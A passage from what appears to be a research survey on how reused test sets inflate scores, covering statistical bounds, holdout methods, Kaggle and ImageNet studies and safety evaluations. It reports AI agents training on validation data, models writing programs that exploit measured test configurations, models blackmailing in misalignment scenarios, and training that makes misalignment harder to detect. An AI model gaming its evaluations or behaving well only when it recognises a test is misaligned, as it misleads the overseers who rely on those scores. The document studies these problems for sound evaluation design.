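The final list will score about 60% on the test set, although the same procedure can only guess at other requests and will still be right on 50% of them. Each list that the optimizer kept is right on about 51.3% of the test items, and the majority vote combines these slight advantages. Picking the best of the 200 lists would give only about 54%. Only the last submission depends on any earlier result, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score this much. Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation grows with √(k/n), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of items.

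### Three sources of error

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons why an apparent improvement may be false in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* The first is selection, since the candidate that scores best out of several has usually also been lucky. The second is repetition, since the chance of wrongly approving at least one worthless change grows with the number of tests. The third is adaptation, where the test items have influenced the candidates themselves.

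Selection and repetition cause errors even if the evaluator uses new items in every round, and statisticians have long had corrections for them. The simplest divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so 20 tests with error rates of 0.25% each have a combined error rate of at most 5%. But it assumes that nobody used the test items to choose the candidates. In the filter example, a correction for 201 tests would require a score of about 55.5% to accept that a list is better than guessing, and the majority list easily exceeds that.

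### An upper bound on the inflation

A short proof in the appendix to Gallego's paper bounds the inflation from all three sources, using standard arguments from adaptive data analysis. In the proof, the evaluator draws *N* items at random from a population. Each candidate's score on an item lies within a range of width *B*, which is 100 percentage points for a pass/fail test. The optimizer receives *k* bits of feedback over the whole search.

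1. Fix everything about the optimizer except the feedback, including its method, its training data and its random choices. Its first candidate is then settled, and every later one depends only on the feedback so far.
2. Draw a tree with a branch for every answer the optimizer could receive. If each answer is one bit, the tree splits in two after each round. With *k* bits in total, it contains at most 2^(k+1) candidates, including the one the search started from.
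3. This tree exists before the evaluator draws any items, so no candidate in it depends on them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws can stray from its expected value, therefore applies to each one. The chance that a given candidate's measured score exceeds its population score by more than *r* is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²).
4. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. This is the union bound. The chance that any candidate in the tree is overrated by more than *r* is thus at most 2^(k+1) · e^(−2Nr²/B²).
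5. Set this equal to the error probability *β* that the evaluator will accept, and solve for *r*.

The result is

r = B · √( ((k+1)·ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

Whatever the optimizer does or intends, it follows one path through the tree, so with probability at least 1 − *β*, none of its candidates is overrated by more than *r*.

The table gives *r* in percentage points for a pass/fail test with *β* at 5%.

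| Bits of feedback | 150 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 19 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 49 | 19 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | over 100 | 59 | 19 |

The form of the feedback therefore matters as much as the number of rounds. A verdict of "better" or "not better" carries one bit. The number of correct answers on 1,000 items carries about 10 bits, so ten rounds of exact scores carry about 100. A list of which items the model passed carries 1,000 bits, and one such list raises the bound on a 1,000-item test from 4.3 points to 59.

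Gallego applies the formula to his own searches for faster programs, which scored each candidate on three configurations. Ten rounds with one bit of feedback each give a bound of *r* ≈ 1.33*B*, which is uninformative because no score can be wrong by more than the whole range *B*. His searches returned detailed measurements instead, around 1,920 bits over ten rounds, which raises the bound to 14.9*B*. To guarantee the result to within a tenth of the range, Gallego would have needed about 530 configurations with one-bit feedback and about 67,000 with detailed feedback. The separate final check was therefore necessary because he could not tell from the scores alone which gains were real, although the bounds do not prove that the scores were inflated.

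### How close an optimizer can come to the bound

Gallego proves that this worst-case bound is tight up to a constant factor if the optimizer can build candidates that detect what kind of item they are given.

Suppose a safety test has 48 requests on 12 topics that are equally common in real use. By chance, it may contain six requests about weapons and two about fraud instead of four of each. A version of the model that is stricter about weapons and laxer about fraud will then score higher, although it is no safer on average. A developer can exploit this by sorting the topics into six pairs. For each pair, the developer submits a version that is stricter on one topic and laxer on the other, and learns only whether it beats the original. This shows which topic has more requests on the test. The final version is stricter on that topic in every pair and laxer on the other.

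This version has exactly the same population score as the original, but its measured score is higher by at least (σ/8)·√(m/N) on average, where *m* is the number of topics and *σ* is how far a version can shift its score on one topic. The square root arises because the two topics in a pair typically differ, by chance, by about √(N/m) items. Over m/2 pairs, these differences add up to a share of the test proportional to √(m/N). The developer needs m/2 bits, so the inflation is of order √(k/N), like the upper bound.

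If *σ* is half the score range, the theorem guarantees an average inflation of about 3 points from six bits of feedback in this example. Gallego's simulation of the attack gives 14 points. The upper bound for six bits is 29 points.

Two earlier papers established how powerful it is to recognize individual items. In one of them, *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that no efficient method of answering can stay accurate on more than about n³ adaptively chosen questions about *n* items. The proof uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers devised to trace pirated copies back to their buyers. The analyst asks a series of questions whose answers expose one hidden item, excludes that item from later questions, and repeats this until almost the whole test set is known. The analyst can then easily find a question on which the set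 is unrepresentative.

*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n² with codes that expose the items one after another in a single interaction. Both results rest on a standard cryptographic assumption and require items with many attributes. They limit how many questions a tester can answer but do not themselves give the √(k/N) rate. They also do not specify the constants, so they do not give a safe number of submissions for a particular test.

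Those papers assume the analyst can ask questions that single out items. Gallego's programs could do this from the start because the testing software passed them each configuration's parameters. If a program can only list particular values, the evaluator can block the attack by drawing test cases from a very large set in which no value is likely. Gallego proves that the inflation is then at most 2σL·√(μ/N), where *L* is the number of values the program lists and *μ* is the probability of the likeliest one. In one example, where the problem size is drawn from about 100,000 values, the cap is 0.018*σ*. When the program can list every value that might come up, the simulated attack gains 0.14*σ*.

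This defense fails against programs that sort values into ranges. In another of Gallego's simulations, sorting produced more than 40 times as much inflation as listing. Similarly, rewording every request in a safety test would probably work against a model that had memorized the exact text, but not against one that recognizes the topic.

### The reusable holdout

Since the inflation depends on how much the optimizer learns, a tester can reduce it by revealing less, for example by adding random noise to every score. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2014 that with suitable noise, the number of items has to grow only with the square root of the number of questions. The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any single item would barely change the probability of any answer. An optimizer can therefore learn about the population but very little about the particular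 items. With n items, this method can answer about n² questions, so Steinke and Ullman's limit leaves little room for a better efficient method that works for all questions.

The same group's reusable holdout gives out even less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call the algorithm Thresholdout. The developer has free use of an open training set and can query the hidden set only through the algorithm:

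1. The developer names a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both sets and compares the gap with a threshold, for example 4 percentage points, after adding noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, the algorithm returns the training-set value, which the developer already knew.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the hidden-set value with noise added, and subtracts one from an overfitting budget.
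5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

When a developer's results carry over to the hidden set, the developer learns only that they carried over. With n hidden items, the number of questions can therefore grow exponentially in n, provided that the number of detected overfits grows more slowly than n². The hidden items must be independent random draws from the population. The open set should come from the same population, since otherwise large gaps between scores on the two sets will soon use up the allowed number of detected overfits.

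The constants in the theorem require about 14 million hidden items to guarantee 100 answers accurate to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten overfits. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and in their own simulation they chose looser settings with 10,000 items. Doing the same is sensible, but the proven guarantee no longer applies.

### The Ladder and its one-bit version

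Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard has to display only the best score so far. For each submission, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the score on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step *η*, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
3. Otherwise it publishes the previous best again.

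On a scale from 0 to 1, there can be only about 1/*η* such improvements, however many submissions there are. The timing of the improvements and the scores the algorithm published are enough to reconstruct all the feedback, and recording them over *T* submissions takes roughly (1/*η*)·log(T/*η*) bits. Putting this number into the tree argument gives a sampling error of order √(log(T/*η*)/(*η*N)), and the step itself adds an error of *η*. A larger step reduces the sampling error but adds more error of its own, and the best choice of *η* gives a total error of order (log(TN)/N)^(1/3).

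With 10,000 items and the best choice of step, Blum and Hardt's theorem bounds the error in the Ladder's published score at about 15 points after 100 submissions and about 17 after 10,000. If the tester published exact scores, the upper bound would be 21.5 points after 100 submissions and uninformative after 10,000. The Ladder's advantage is small for short searches and grows with the number of submissions.

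However, participants learn nothing about submissions that are not clear improvements, including those with small but real gains. The guarantee also covers only the best score. Blum and Hardt offer a version that uses a significance test to set the step automatically. They acknowledge that this use of the test is heuristic because it ignores adaptation and repetition.

The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, up to logarithmic factors. A developer who can see a partner company's results effectively has a second account.

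*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reduces the reply to a single bit that tells the optimizer whether the candidate beat the best so far. The tester sets no minimum step, but fixes in advance both the number of queries, *T*, and the number of improvements after which the search must stop. Because the first candidate always counts as an improvement, the feedback up to the *j*-th improvement can take at most C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1) forms, the number of ways to choose the other *j* − 1 improvements from the remaining *T* − 1 queries.

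With 5,000 items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the margin of error is 2.4 points for the first candidate and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. By then, about 14 million feedback histories are possible, but the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. These margins hold for all the improvements at once, with 95% confidence. The optimizer must never see a score, but this restriction reduced the performance of Bertran and colleagues' research agents only slightly.

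### REUSE

A developer may care less about the exact score than about whether each new version is really better than the last. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for this case. In each round, the optimizer proposes *K* candidates, and the evaluator either promotes one to replace the current version or rejects them all. The optimizer receives only this decision as feedback.

REUSE compares a candidate with the current version on a pass/fail test using only the items where one passes and the other fails. If the candidate is no better, it should win each of these items with a probability of at most one half. REUSE calculates the probability that a fair coin, tossed once per item, would give at least as many heads as the candidate has wins, and the candidate qualifies if this probability is small enough. If several qualify, the one with the largest measured gain replaces the current version.

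What counts as small enough depends on the history. Suppose the search is in round *t* and has already made *p* promotions. These could have occurred in C(t−1, p) combinations of rounds, with *K* possible winners each time, so there are C(t−1, p)·K^p possible histories. Each history leads to a definite set of *K* candidates that does not otherwise depend on the test items. REUSE divides a total error probability *α* among all of these comparisons, so each one receives

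δ = α / ( t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) )

The factor t(t+1) corrects for repeated testing, the extra factor of *K* for selection within the round, and the number of histories for adaptation. The allowances total at most *α* over all rounds, histories and candidates, so with probability at least 1 − *α*, every promotion in the search is a real improvement. REUSE uses part of each allowance for this test and the rest for a lower limit on the size of the gain. The sum of these limits is a certified lower limit on total progress, which the evaluator hides from the optimizer during the search.

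The guarantee holds only if the evaluator draws the items independently at random, the items play no part in development, and the optimizer receives no information about them except the promotion decisions. The guarantee also becomes harder to satisfy as the search goes on. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2d·ln(2/δ)/N), where *d* is the share of items on which the two versions disagree. The table applies this formula to a test with 2,000 items, eight candidates per round, an *α* of 5% and disagreement on 10% of the items.

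| Round | Earlier promotions | Allowance *δ* | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 0 | 0.00000008 | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 3 | about 10^(−17) | 6.3 points |

A candidate has to win about 127 of the 200 disagreements in the first round, and about 163 in round 200 after three promotions. Real improvements usually become smaller as a system gets better, so REUSE is likely to reject more of them when they are hardest to find. Some increase in the threshold is unavoidable, however. Sun and colleagues prove that for a broad class of rules with a fixed threshold at each stage, an optimizer can eventually force a false promotion if the thresholds do not rise at a comparable rate.

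### Safety evaluations that break the assumptions

None of these methods was developed specifically for safety evaluations, and many such evaluations do not meet their conditions. *N* in the formulas counts independent draws, but safety benchmarks often contain many variations on a few scenarios. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates and a model nearly always responds the same way to every prompt from a given template, the effective *N* is close to 20. After ten bits of feedback, the upper bound is then 52 points, compared with 7.3 for 1,000 independent items.

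Often the items are not a random sample from any defined population. Red teams write attacks they expect to work and keep those that broke earlier models. These attacks are useful for finding flaws, but their score does not estimate a population average, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, and adding more items of the same kind does not help. Even with random items, all of these guarantees concern an average. REUSE could correctly promote a version that refuses more harmful requests overall but has become worse at refusing a rare and catastrophic kind. Sun and colleagues leave joint control of safety and other secondary measures to future work.

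Developers also often want transcripts, because they can't work out what to fix from a verdict alone. If a model chooses among 100,000 possible tokens, each token can carry up to about 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token transcript can carry up to about 16,600. By the formula, one such transcript makes the bound for a 1,000-item test uninformative. This figure is an upper limit, because ordinary text is predictable and much of a transcript reflects the model rather than the choice of items. But nobody has a reliable way to measure how much of the information in a transcript a developer could use to fit the test.

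Evaluators can avoid this conflict by using two sets, as Sun and colleagues do in their experiments. The developer gets detailed results from a development set and only promotion decisions from the other. This works if there are enough independent scenarios for both. An evaluator with only 20 scenarios would have ten for each set, which puts the upper bound at 43 points even before the developer has received any feedback.

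## Whether reused test sets mislead in practice

The bounds on inflation cover the worst case. Developers and agents in real projects may produce far less inflation, and the two earliest large studies, both from 2019 and both about human researchers, suggest that they usually do.

### Image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions

By 2019, researchers had spent about ten years tuning image classifiers on the test sets of CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, including the source of the images and the instructions for labelers. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet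 test set, where the best model scored 72%, down from 83%.

Chance could explain only about one point of the ImageNet drop, since the new set had 10,000 images. Either years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, or the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing older and newer models. Newer models came from more tuning on the test set, so they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the scores, but they tended to lose less. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

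This does not rule out a little overfitting, because a harder test also leaves more room for improvement. Between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the best model in the study, errors fell by 61% on the old ImageNet test and by 50% on the new one. Either harder images or mild overfitting could explain that difference.

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part and doesn't tell participants which items are in which. Participants see their public score after every submission, but their private score only when the competition ends. Because a random split makes both parts equally hard, a public score that exceeds the private one by more than chance would explain suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) examined 120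 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

In one popular competition, participants made 35,247 submissions, which were scored on 249,344 public test items. If each submission returned an exact score, the upper bound on how much reuse could inflate the public scores would be over 90 points. Yet the public and private scores stayed almost equal, even among the top 10% of submissions. In another popular competition, the public scores of the top submissions were about one point too high. Statistical tests found more discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, although even a tiny effect is detectable on test sets of this size.

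Of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, five had larger gaps between public and private scores. One had a non-random split. Another had about 4,000 items from only seven people, so its effective size was much smaller. In the other three, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later history of the site, also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

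### Research agents and short descriptions

AI agents can run far more experiments than a human team, so the reassuring results from human researchers might not apply to them. Bertran and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus agents on eight tasks that included classifying images, modeling language and predicting which answers people prefer. An agent called the explorer wrote training code, trained a model, requested its score on a validation set and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. Bertran and colleagues compared these scores with scores on a final set that the explorer never touched. The two stayed close throughout on all eight tasks.

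The researchers then asked how much the explorer's success owed to the validation set. Each time it reached a new best score, they took the following steps:

1. A second agent read the explorer's records and summarized its strategy in at most 32 tokens.
2. A third agent, the reproducer, received this summary and the training data. It saw neither the explorer's code nor the validation set.
3. The reproducer trained a model, and the researchers compared its validation score with the explorer's.

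The reproducer matched or beat the explorer at 38 of 41 such checkpoints. With an empty summary, it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so it needed the summaries to reproduce the explorer's improvements. On one language task, the strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8.

A reproduction counted as "matched" if its score was at most 5% lower in relative terms, which is generous. If the explorer scored 94%, a reproducer could match it with 90%. The reproductions are therefore evidence against large overfitting, but the direct comparison with the final set is better evidence against small amounts of it.

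Bertran and colleagues explain the results by description length. A researcher may look at hundreds of validation scores but usually ends up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. Anyone who knows the field can rebuild the model from that list. The validation set can influence the rebuilt model only through the list, so the list's length limits how much the model can overfit that set.

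In the tree argument, the number of possible summaries replaces the number of feedback histories. With 5,000 validation items and 100,000 possible tokens, the upper bound is about 41 points for 200 exact scores and about 20 for a 32-token summary. The true limit for the summary is probably much lower, because few 32-token strings describe a sensible training recipe, but nobody has worked out how much lower. Strictly, the guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's original.

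Even a short description can encode an answer with an inflated test score. Thirty-two tokens can hold about 530 bits, and Blum and Hardt's attack with 200 random lists needs only 200 bits to record which lists scored above 50%. A recipient who could regenerate the lists could rebuild the inflated answer from those 200 bits. Ordinary research avoids this problem because researchers and agents use their descriptions for choices that work on any sample.

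Explorers did about as well on the final set when they received one-bit feedback as when they received full scores, which supports the same account. The options they were choosing between evidently had effects large enough to show up in yes-or-no feedback.

Other explanations may also be true. Different teams' models often agree on most test items, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer distinct candidates. Tests with many categories, such as ImageNet, are also harder to overfit than tests with only two, such as a test of a filter that labels requests harmful or harmless.

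Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They told the explorers that their only objective was to maximize validation accuracy, and they put the validation examples and labels in the explorers' workspace. On five tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the final set. The agents had trained on the validation data. Reproducers working from 128-token summaries failed to match any of these 38 results, and they also fell short at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. An evaluator could use failed reproduction as a test for overfitting, at least in cases this blatant.

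### Frequent errors of small size

A final score can be nearly right even if many of the changes that led to it were worthless. Sun and colleagues checked both the score and the changes in the experiment that accompanied REUSE, their rule for approving changes to a system. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each search lasted 200 rounds and reused one evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 items. They ran 30 searches for each combination of method and set size. They counted an approved change as a false promotion if the new version did no better than its predecessor on 50,000 separate items.

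The table gives results for 2,000 items. Gains and overstatements are in percentage points.

| Rule for promoting a change | Promotions per search | False promotions | Real gain | Overstatement of the final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among the candidates | 13.0 | 19.2% | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| "Elite", a population-based search | 14.3 | 20.7% | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Error rate divided equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 | 0.21 |
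| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Simply promoting the highest scorer led to a false promotion about one time in five, but it overstated the final gain by less than half a point out of seven. Most of the false promotions must have left performance unchanged or slightly worse. A developer who only wants a good final system loses almost nothing by ignoring them, but an auditor who assumes that every approved change is an improvement would be wrong about a fifth of the time. Using more test items reduced the overstatement to 0.15 points but hardly affected the share of false promotions, which was still 17% with 10,000 items.

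REUSE made no false promotions in roughly 270 promotions across both sizes. Dividing the error rate equally produced none either, even though that method ignores adaptation, so the experiment does not show that correcting for adaptation was necessary here. In practice, REUSE's advantage was approving more of the real improvements. A likely reason is that it reserves a large share of its permitted error for the early rounds, when the big gains tend to come. With 10,000 items, the equal division nearly matched it, at 6.90 points against REUSE's 7.19.

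*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly modest effect when language models analyzed randomized experiments. The true treatment effect was always zero, so an analysis at the usual 5% level should have reported a significant effect 5% of the time. Eleven models each had ten rounds to revise their analysis after seeing its result, then chose which version to report. They reported a false effect 11.1% of the time. Their first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, showed a false effect 7.5% of the time, so revising and choosing among versions added about 3.6 points. When the researchers fixed the analysis of each batch of data before revealing its outcomes, the rate was 6.8%.

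### Gains that vanish on other kinds of cases

The results are much worse in Gallego's searches for faster graphics programs, where 16 of 53 gains (30%) did not carry over to an unseen configuration. Gallego classified the failures by cause.

| Cause of the failure | Gains affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program favored the measured configurations and neglected others | 9 | 8.14 times the original speed became 0.90 times |
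| The program gave wrong results in a part of the code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5 times the original speed, then wrong answers |
| The method suited the statistics of the measured data | 3 | 6.87 times became 1.02 times when the data were less even |
| The hardware had no speed left to gain | 2 | 1.40 times became 1.01 times |

At least one program in the first row did not check which configuration it was running on. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a shared routine, which doubled the speed in the measured mode, where each thread used the routine three times. In the unseen mode, each thread used it 15 times and ran out of fast memory, and speed fell to a third of the original. That mode did not appear in the model's notes from any of the ten rounds. A reviewer looking for suspicious conditions in the code would not have found any.

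Written rules did not prevent the problem either. The task behind the 8.14-fold gain forbade building configuration values into the program as constants. The winning program did not break this rule, because it read the value at run time and then branched on it. When Gallego repeated this search, the new winner used a different shortcut and was almost exactly as slow as the first on the unseen configuration, at 0.89 times the original speed. A failure on another task in the first row did not recur, because the repeated search found no gain on that task.

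Removing the unseen configuration from the task descriptions that disclosed it hardly changed the number of searches that passed the final check, which went from seven of nine to eight of nine. On most of these tasks, a general program could handle the unseen case just as well. The disclosure mattered where that case required different arithmetic, as in the search whose result fell to 0.68 times the original speed. In one search without the disclosure, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the hidden value, a standard size in cryptography that it could guess. It had also optimized the other sizes, so the gain was real.

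Kaggle's private items are a random sample from the same source as the public ones, but for the final check Gallego chose unseen configurations of a different kind, such as a new problem size or a different number system. The 30% therefore reflects both overfitting and the difficulty of the new cases, the two explanations that Recht and colleagues had to separate. These are still failures, because the tasks required programs that work on any configuration.

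Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, has a related problem. Visitors type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, luck alone would put the best score about two standard errors above its true value on average. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, including those of private versions.

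Private testing also gave companies more of the site's questions, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the site's data. They trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of this data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the site's own questions. This shows how much a model can gain by learning what Arena visitors ask and like, but not whether the companies trained this way or how much of the gain would carry over to other users. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose that Cohere had complained that the site showed its model too rarely.

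### Safety training checked on other scenarios

Evidence on safety scores is scarcer, but it shows the same contrast between new items and new kinds of cases. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes test scenarios in which a model has a goal and no ethical way to achieve it. Models from several companies often chose to do harm in these scenarios, for example by blackmailing someone. The scenarios became a well-known safety evaluation, and an obvious way to improve the score is to train on similar ones.

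Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling those in a misalignment evaluation. The training reduced the rate of misalignment on that evaluation but not on a held-out set of automated audits, which examine the model in other situations. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

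Other kinds of training did generalize. Anthropic found that training on documents about the principles it wants its Claude models to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, improved alignment even though neither resembles the evaluation. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) summarizes Anthropic's figures for a third kind of material, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens of this material improved the evaluation score as much as about 85 million tokens of evaluation-like scenarios, and the model trained on it did better on the held-out audits. According to the same summary, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on evaluation-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but still misbehaved in situations unlike its training.

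The two kinds of training produced the same score, so a reader who saw only that score could not tell which model was safer. New scenarios of the same type would probably not help either, since a model that has learned how to act in this type of dilemma would pass those too.

*ToolHazard* (2026) reports a more favorable result for agent hijacking. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in simulated environments and tested them in others with substantially different tools and data. The models became safer and better at their ordinary tasks, both there and on AgentDojo, a benchmark built by another group. The training gave full reward only when the model completed its task without being hijacked, so refusing to act earned nothing. This removed one easy way to raise a safety score without improving the model, which may partly explain why the gains carried over.

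Held-out audits can also become less reliable with reuse. Once a company uses them to choose between training methods, they become part of development. Choosing once among a handful of methods reveals only a few bits of information about the audit, but repeating the comparison for every new model and reading the transcripts each time reveals much more.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the number of items. The Kaggle competitions with small gaps mostly had thousands of items or more, while Gallego's searches scored each program on three configurations. Even if those three had been a random sample and the models had received no feedback, the upper bound on the gap would have been 78% of the score range. Many safety benchmarks have a few hundred prompts from a few templates, which makes them closer to Gallego's searches than to the Kaggle competitions.

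A large test set does not help by itself if its cases differ recognizably from the cases they stand for. Kaggle avoids this problem by splitting its data at random, so that no feature distinguishes public items from private ones. Gallego's programs, however, could read which configuration they were running on, and a model in a safety test can read the scenario. Short descriptions limit how closely a system can fit the accidents of a sample, but they offer no protection here. A shortcut that works on every test case can be very short, such as the one-line condition for Opus's fast path or the rule "behave well in anything that looks like a test."

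For the same reason, the check has to match how the score will be used. Fresh items from the same source show whether a developer has fitted the original test items, but they provide little evidence about whether the gains extend to deployment, where users bring requests that no test designer wrote. Anthropic's audits and Gallego's unseen configurations both addressed the question of deployment.

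The role of the optimizer's instructions is less certain. Bertran and colleagues' agents overfit only when told to maximize the score at all costs, but in those runs they could also see the validation data, and the validation set was often smaller. On three of the eight tasks, only the instruction and the access changed, and the agents still trained on the validation data, so this behavior did not depend on a smaller set. Gallego's models exploited their tests without any such instruction, which suggests that access matters more than wording. Two experiments would help settle this. One would give agents the aggressive instruction but show them only scores, and the other would give them the neutral instruction and full access to the items.

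## Secret and rotating test sets

Evaluators can make overfitting harder by keeping test items secret. Leaks are common enough to justify this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 language models. But secrecy weakens as a test is used, because every result that reaches a developer reveals some information about the hidden items. A company that runs its own model for an outside evaluator can usually read the items in full.

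### Four ways to hide a test

A permanently private set stays with the evaluator, who tests every model on the same items. A final gate is a private set that the evaluator uses once, after development has ended. The evaluator replaces the items in a rotating set on a schedule or after a certain amount of use. With fresh items, people or programs write a new test for each model.

| Design | Whom it stops | Whom it does not stop |
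|---|---|---|
| Permanently private set | A developer or search agent that would train on the items | A developer who gets many results back, or who records the items while the model answers them |
| Final gate | A developer or search agent that tunes against results, because none arrive in time | A developer who has guessed what the gate contains |
| Rotating set | A developer who has slowly fitted or collected the old items | A developer who iterates quickly between rotations |
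| Fresh items | A developer who has fitted any earlier test | A developer who can run or imitate the process that writes the items |

None of these designs stops an outside attacker, who targets the deployed system rather than the test items. MLCommons acknowledges that an expert who adapts to one model would get many more unsafe answers than the prompts in its *AILuminate* safety benchmark do. In an exploratory study for the benchmark, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model that can recognize a test, because the model reads each item when it answers.

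A final gate gives the best protection against tuning, but only on its first use. If a developer fails it, changes the model and tries again, the gate becomes a reused test set. Protection also weakens as more models take the test. With 1,000 independent items, there is at most a 5% chance that one finished model's measured score exceeds its population score by more than 3.9 points. If 20 finalists take the test and the evaluator picks the best, the margin must rise to 5.5 points to keep the same 5% limit across all of them.

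ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, used two hidden test sets in its 2025 competition. The public standings showed scores on one set, and the other decided the winners at the end. Entrants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores, so they could not wait for a good result before deciding to publish.

### When to replace a set

The bound on how far feedback can inflate a score also gives a rule for replacing a set. Suppose an evaluator accepts an overstatement of at most *e*, as a share of the score range, with error probability *β*. Solving the bound for the number of bits of feedback, *k*, gives

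k ≤ (2Ne² − ln(1/β)) / ln 2 − 1

where *N* is the number of independent items. The evaluator keeps a running total of the bits and replaces the set before the total passes this limit.

With an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, a set of 1,000 items allows 23 one-bit answers. Here 2Ne² is 20 and ln(1/β) is about 3, so the difference is 17. Dividing that by 0.693 gives 24.5, and subtracting 1 and rounding down gives 23. For 10,000 items, the same calculation gives a limit of 283. The table shows how much the limit falls when the feedback is more detailed.

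| Form of each reply | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 23 replies | 283 replies |
| Score to the nearest percent | 3 | 42 |
| Exact score | 2 | 21 |
| List of items passed | 0 | 0 |

A developer who receives one pass/fail verdict a week could therefore use the 1,000-item set for 23 weeks. If the evaluator sent exact scores instead, which carry about 10 bits each, the set would last two weeks.

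A test set supports fewer pass/fail answers when the evaluator wants more accuracy. If the error must be at most 5 points instead of 10, the smaller set supports one answer and the larger set supports 66.

To keep the error to 10 points, an evaluator needs about 185 items before giving any feedback, plus about 35 more for each one-bit answer. With 5,000 items, the evaluator can give 138 answers from one large set but only 115 from five sets of 1,000 used in turn. Splitting the items may still be wise, since a leak would then spoil only one set.

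The total has to include every route by which results reach someone who can change a later model, such as published scores of related models or a remark by the evaluator's staff. Replacing the set resets the total to zero only if the new items are independent draws from the same population and no developer has learned anything about them. Replacing part of the set helps in proportion to the share replaced. If tuning has inflated a score by 10 points across the whole set and the evaluator replaces a random half of the items, about 5 points of inflation remain.

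This rule is cautious because it covers the worst case, and most developers inflate their scores far less than that. But it doesn't protect against theft, since one stolen copy ruins a test set no matter how little feedback the evaluator has given.

MLCommons (2026) instead plans to retire AILuminate prompts when they stop distinguishing between systems, when nearly every system passes them, or when results on different prompts become correlated. These signs come from real results and need no worst-case assumptions, but they are ambiguous. If every model passes a prompt, the prompt may have leaked or the models may have become safer. The signs also appear only after a prompt has lost some of its value, so an evaluator can use them alongside a running total of feedback, which gives advance warning.

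### Guessable items

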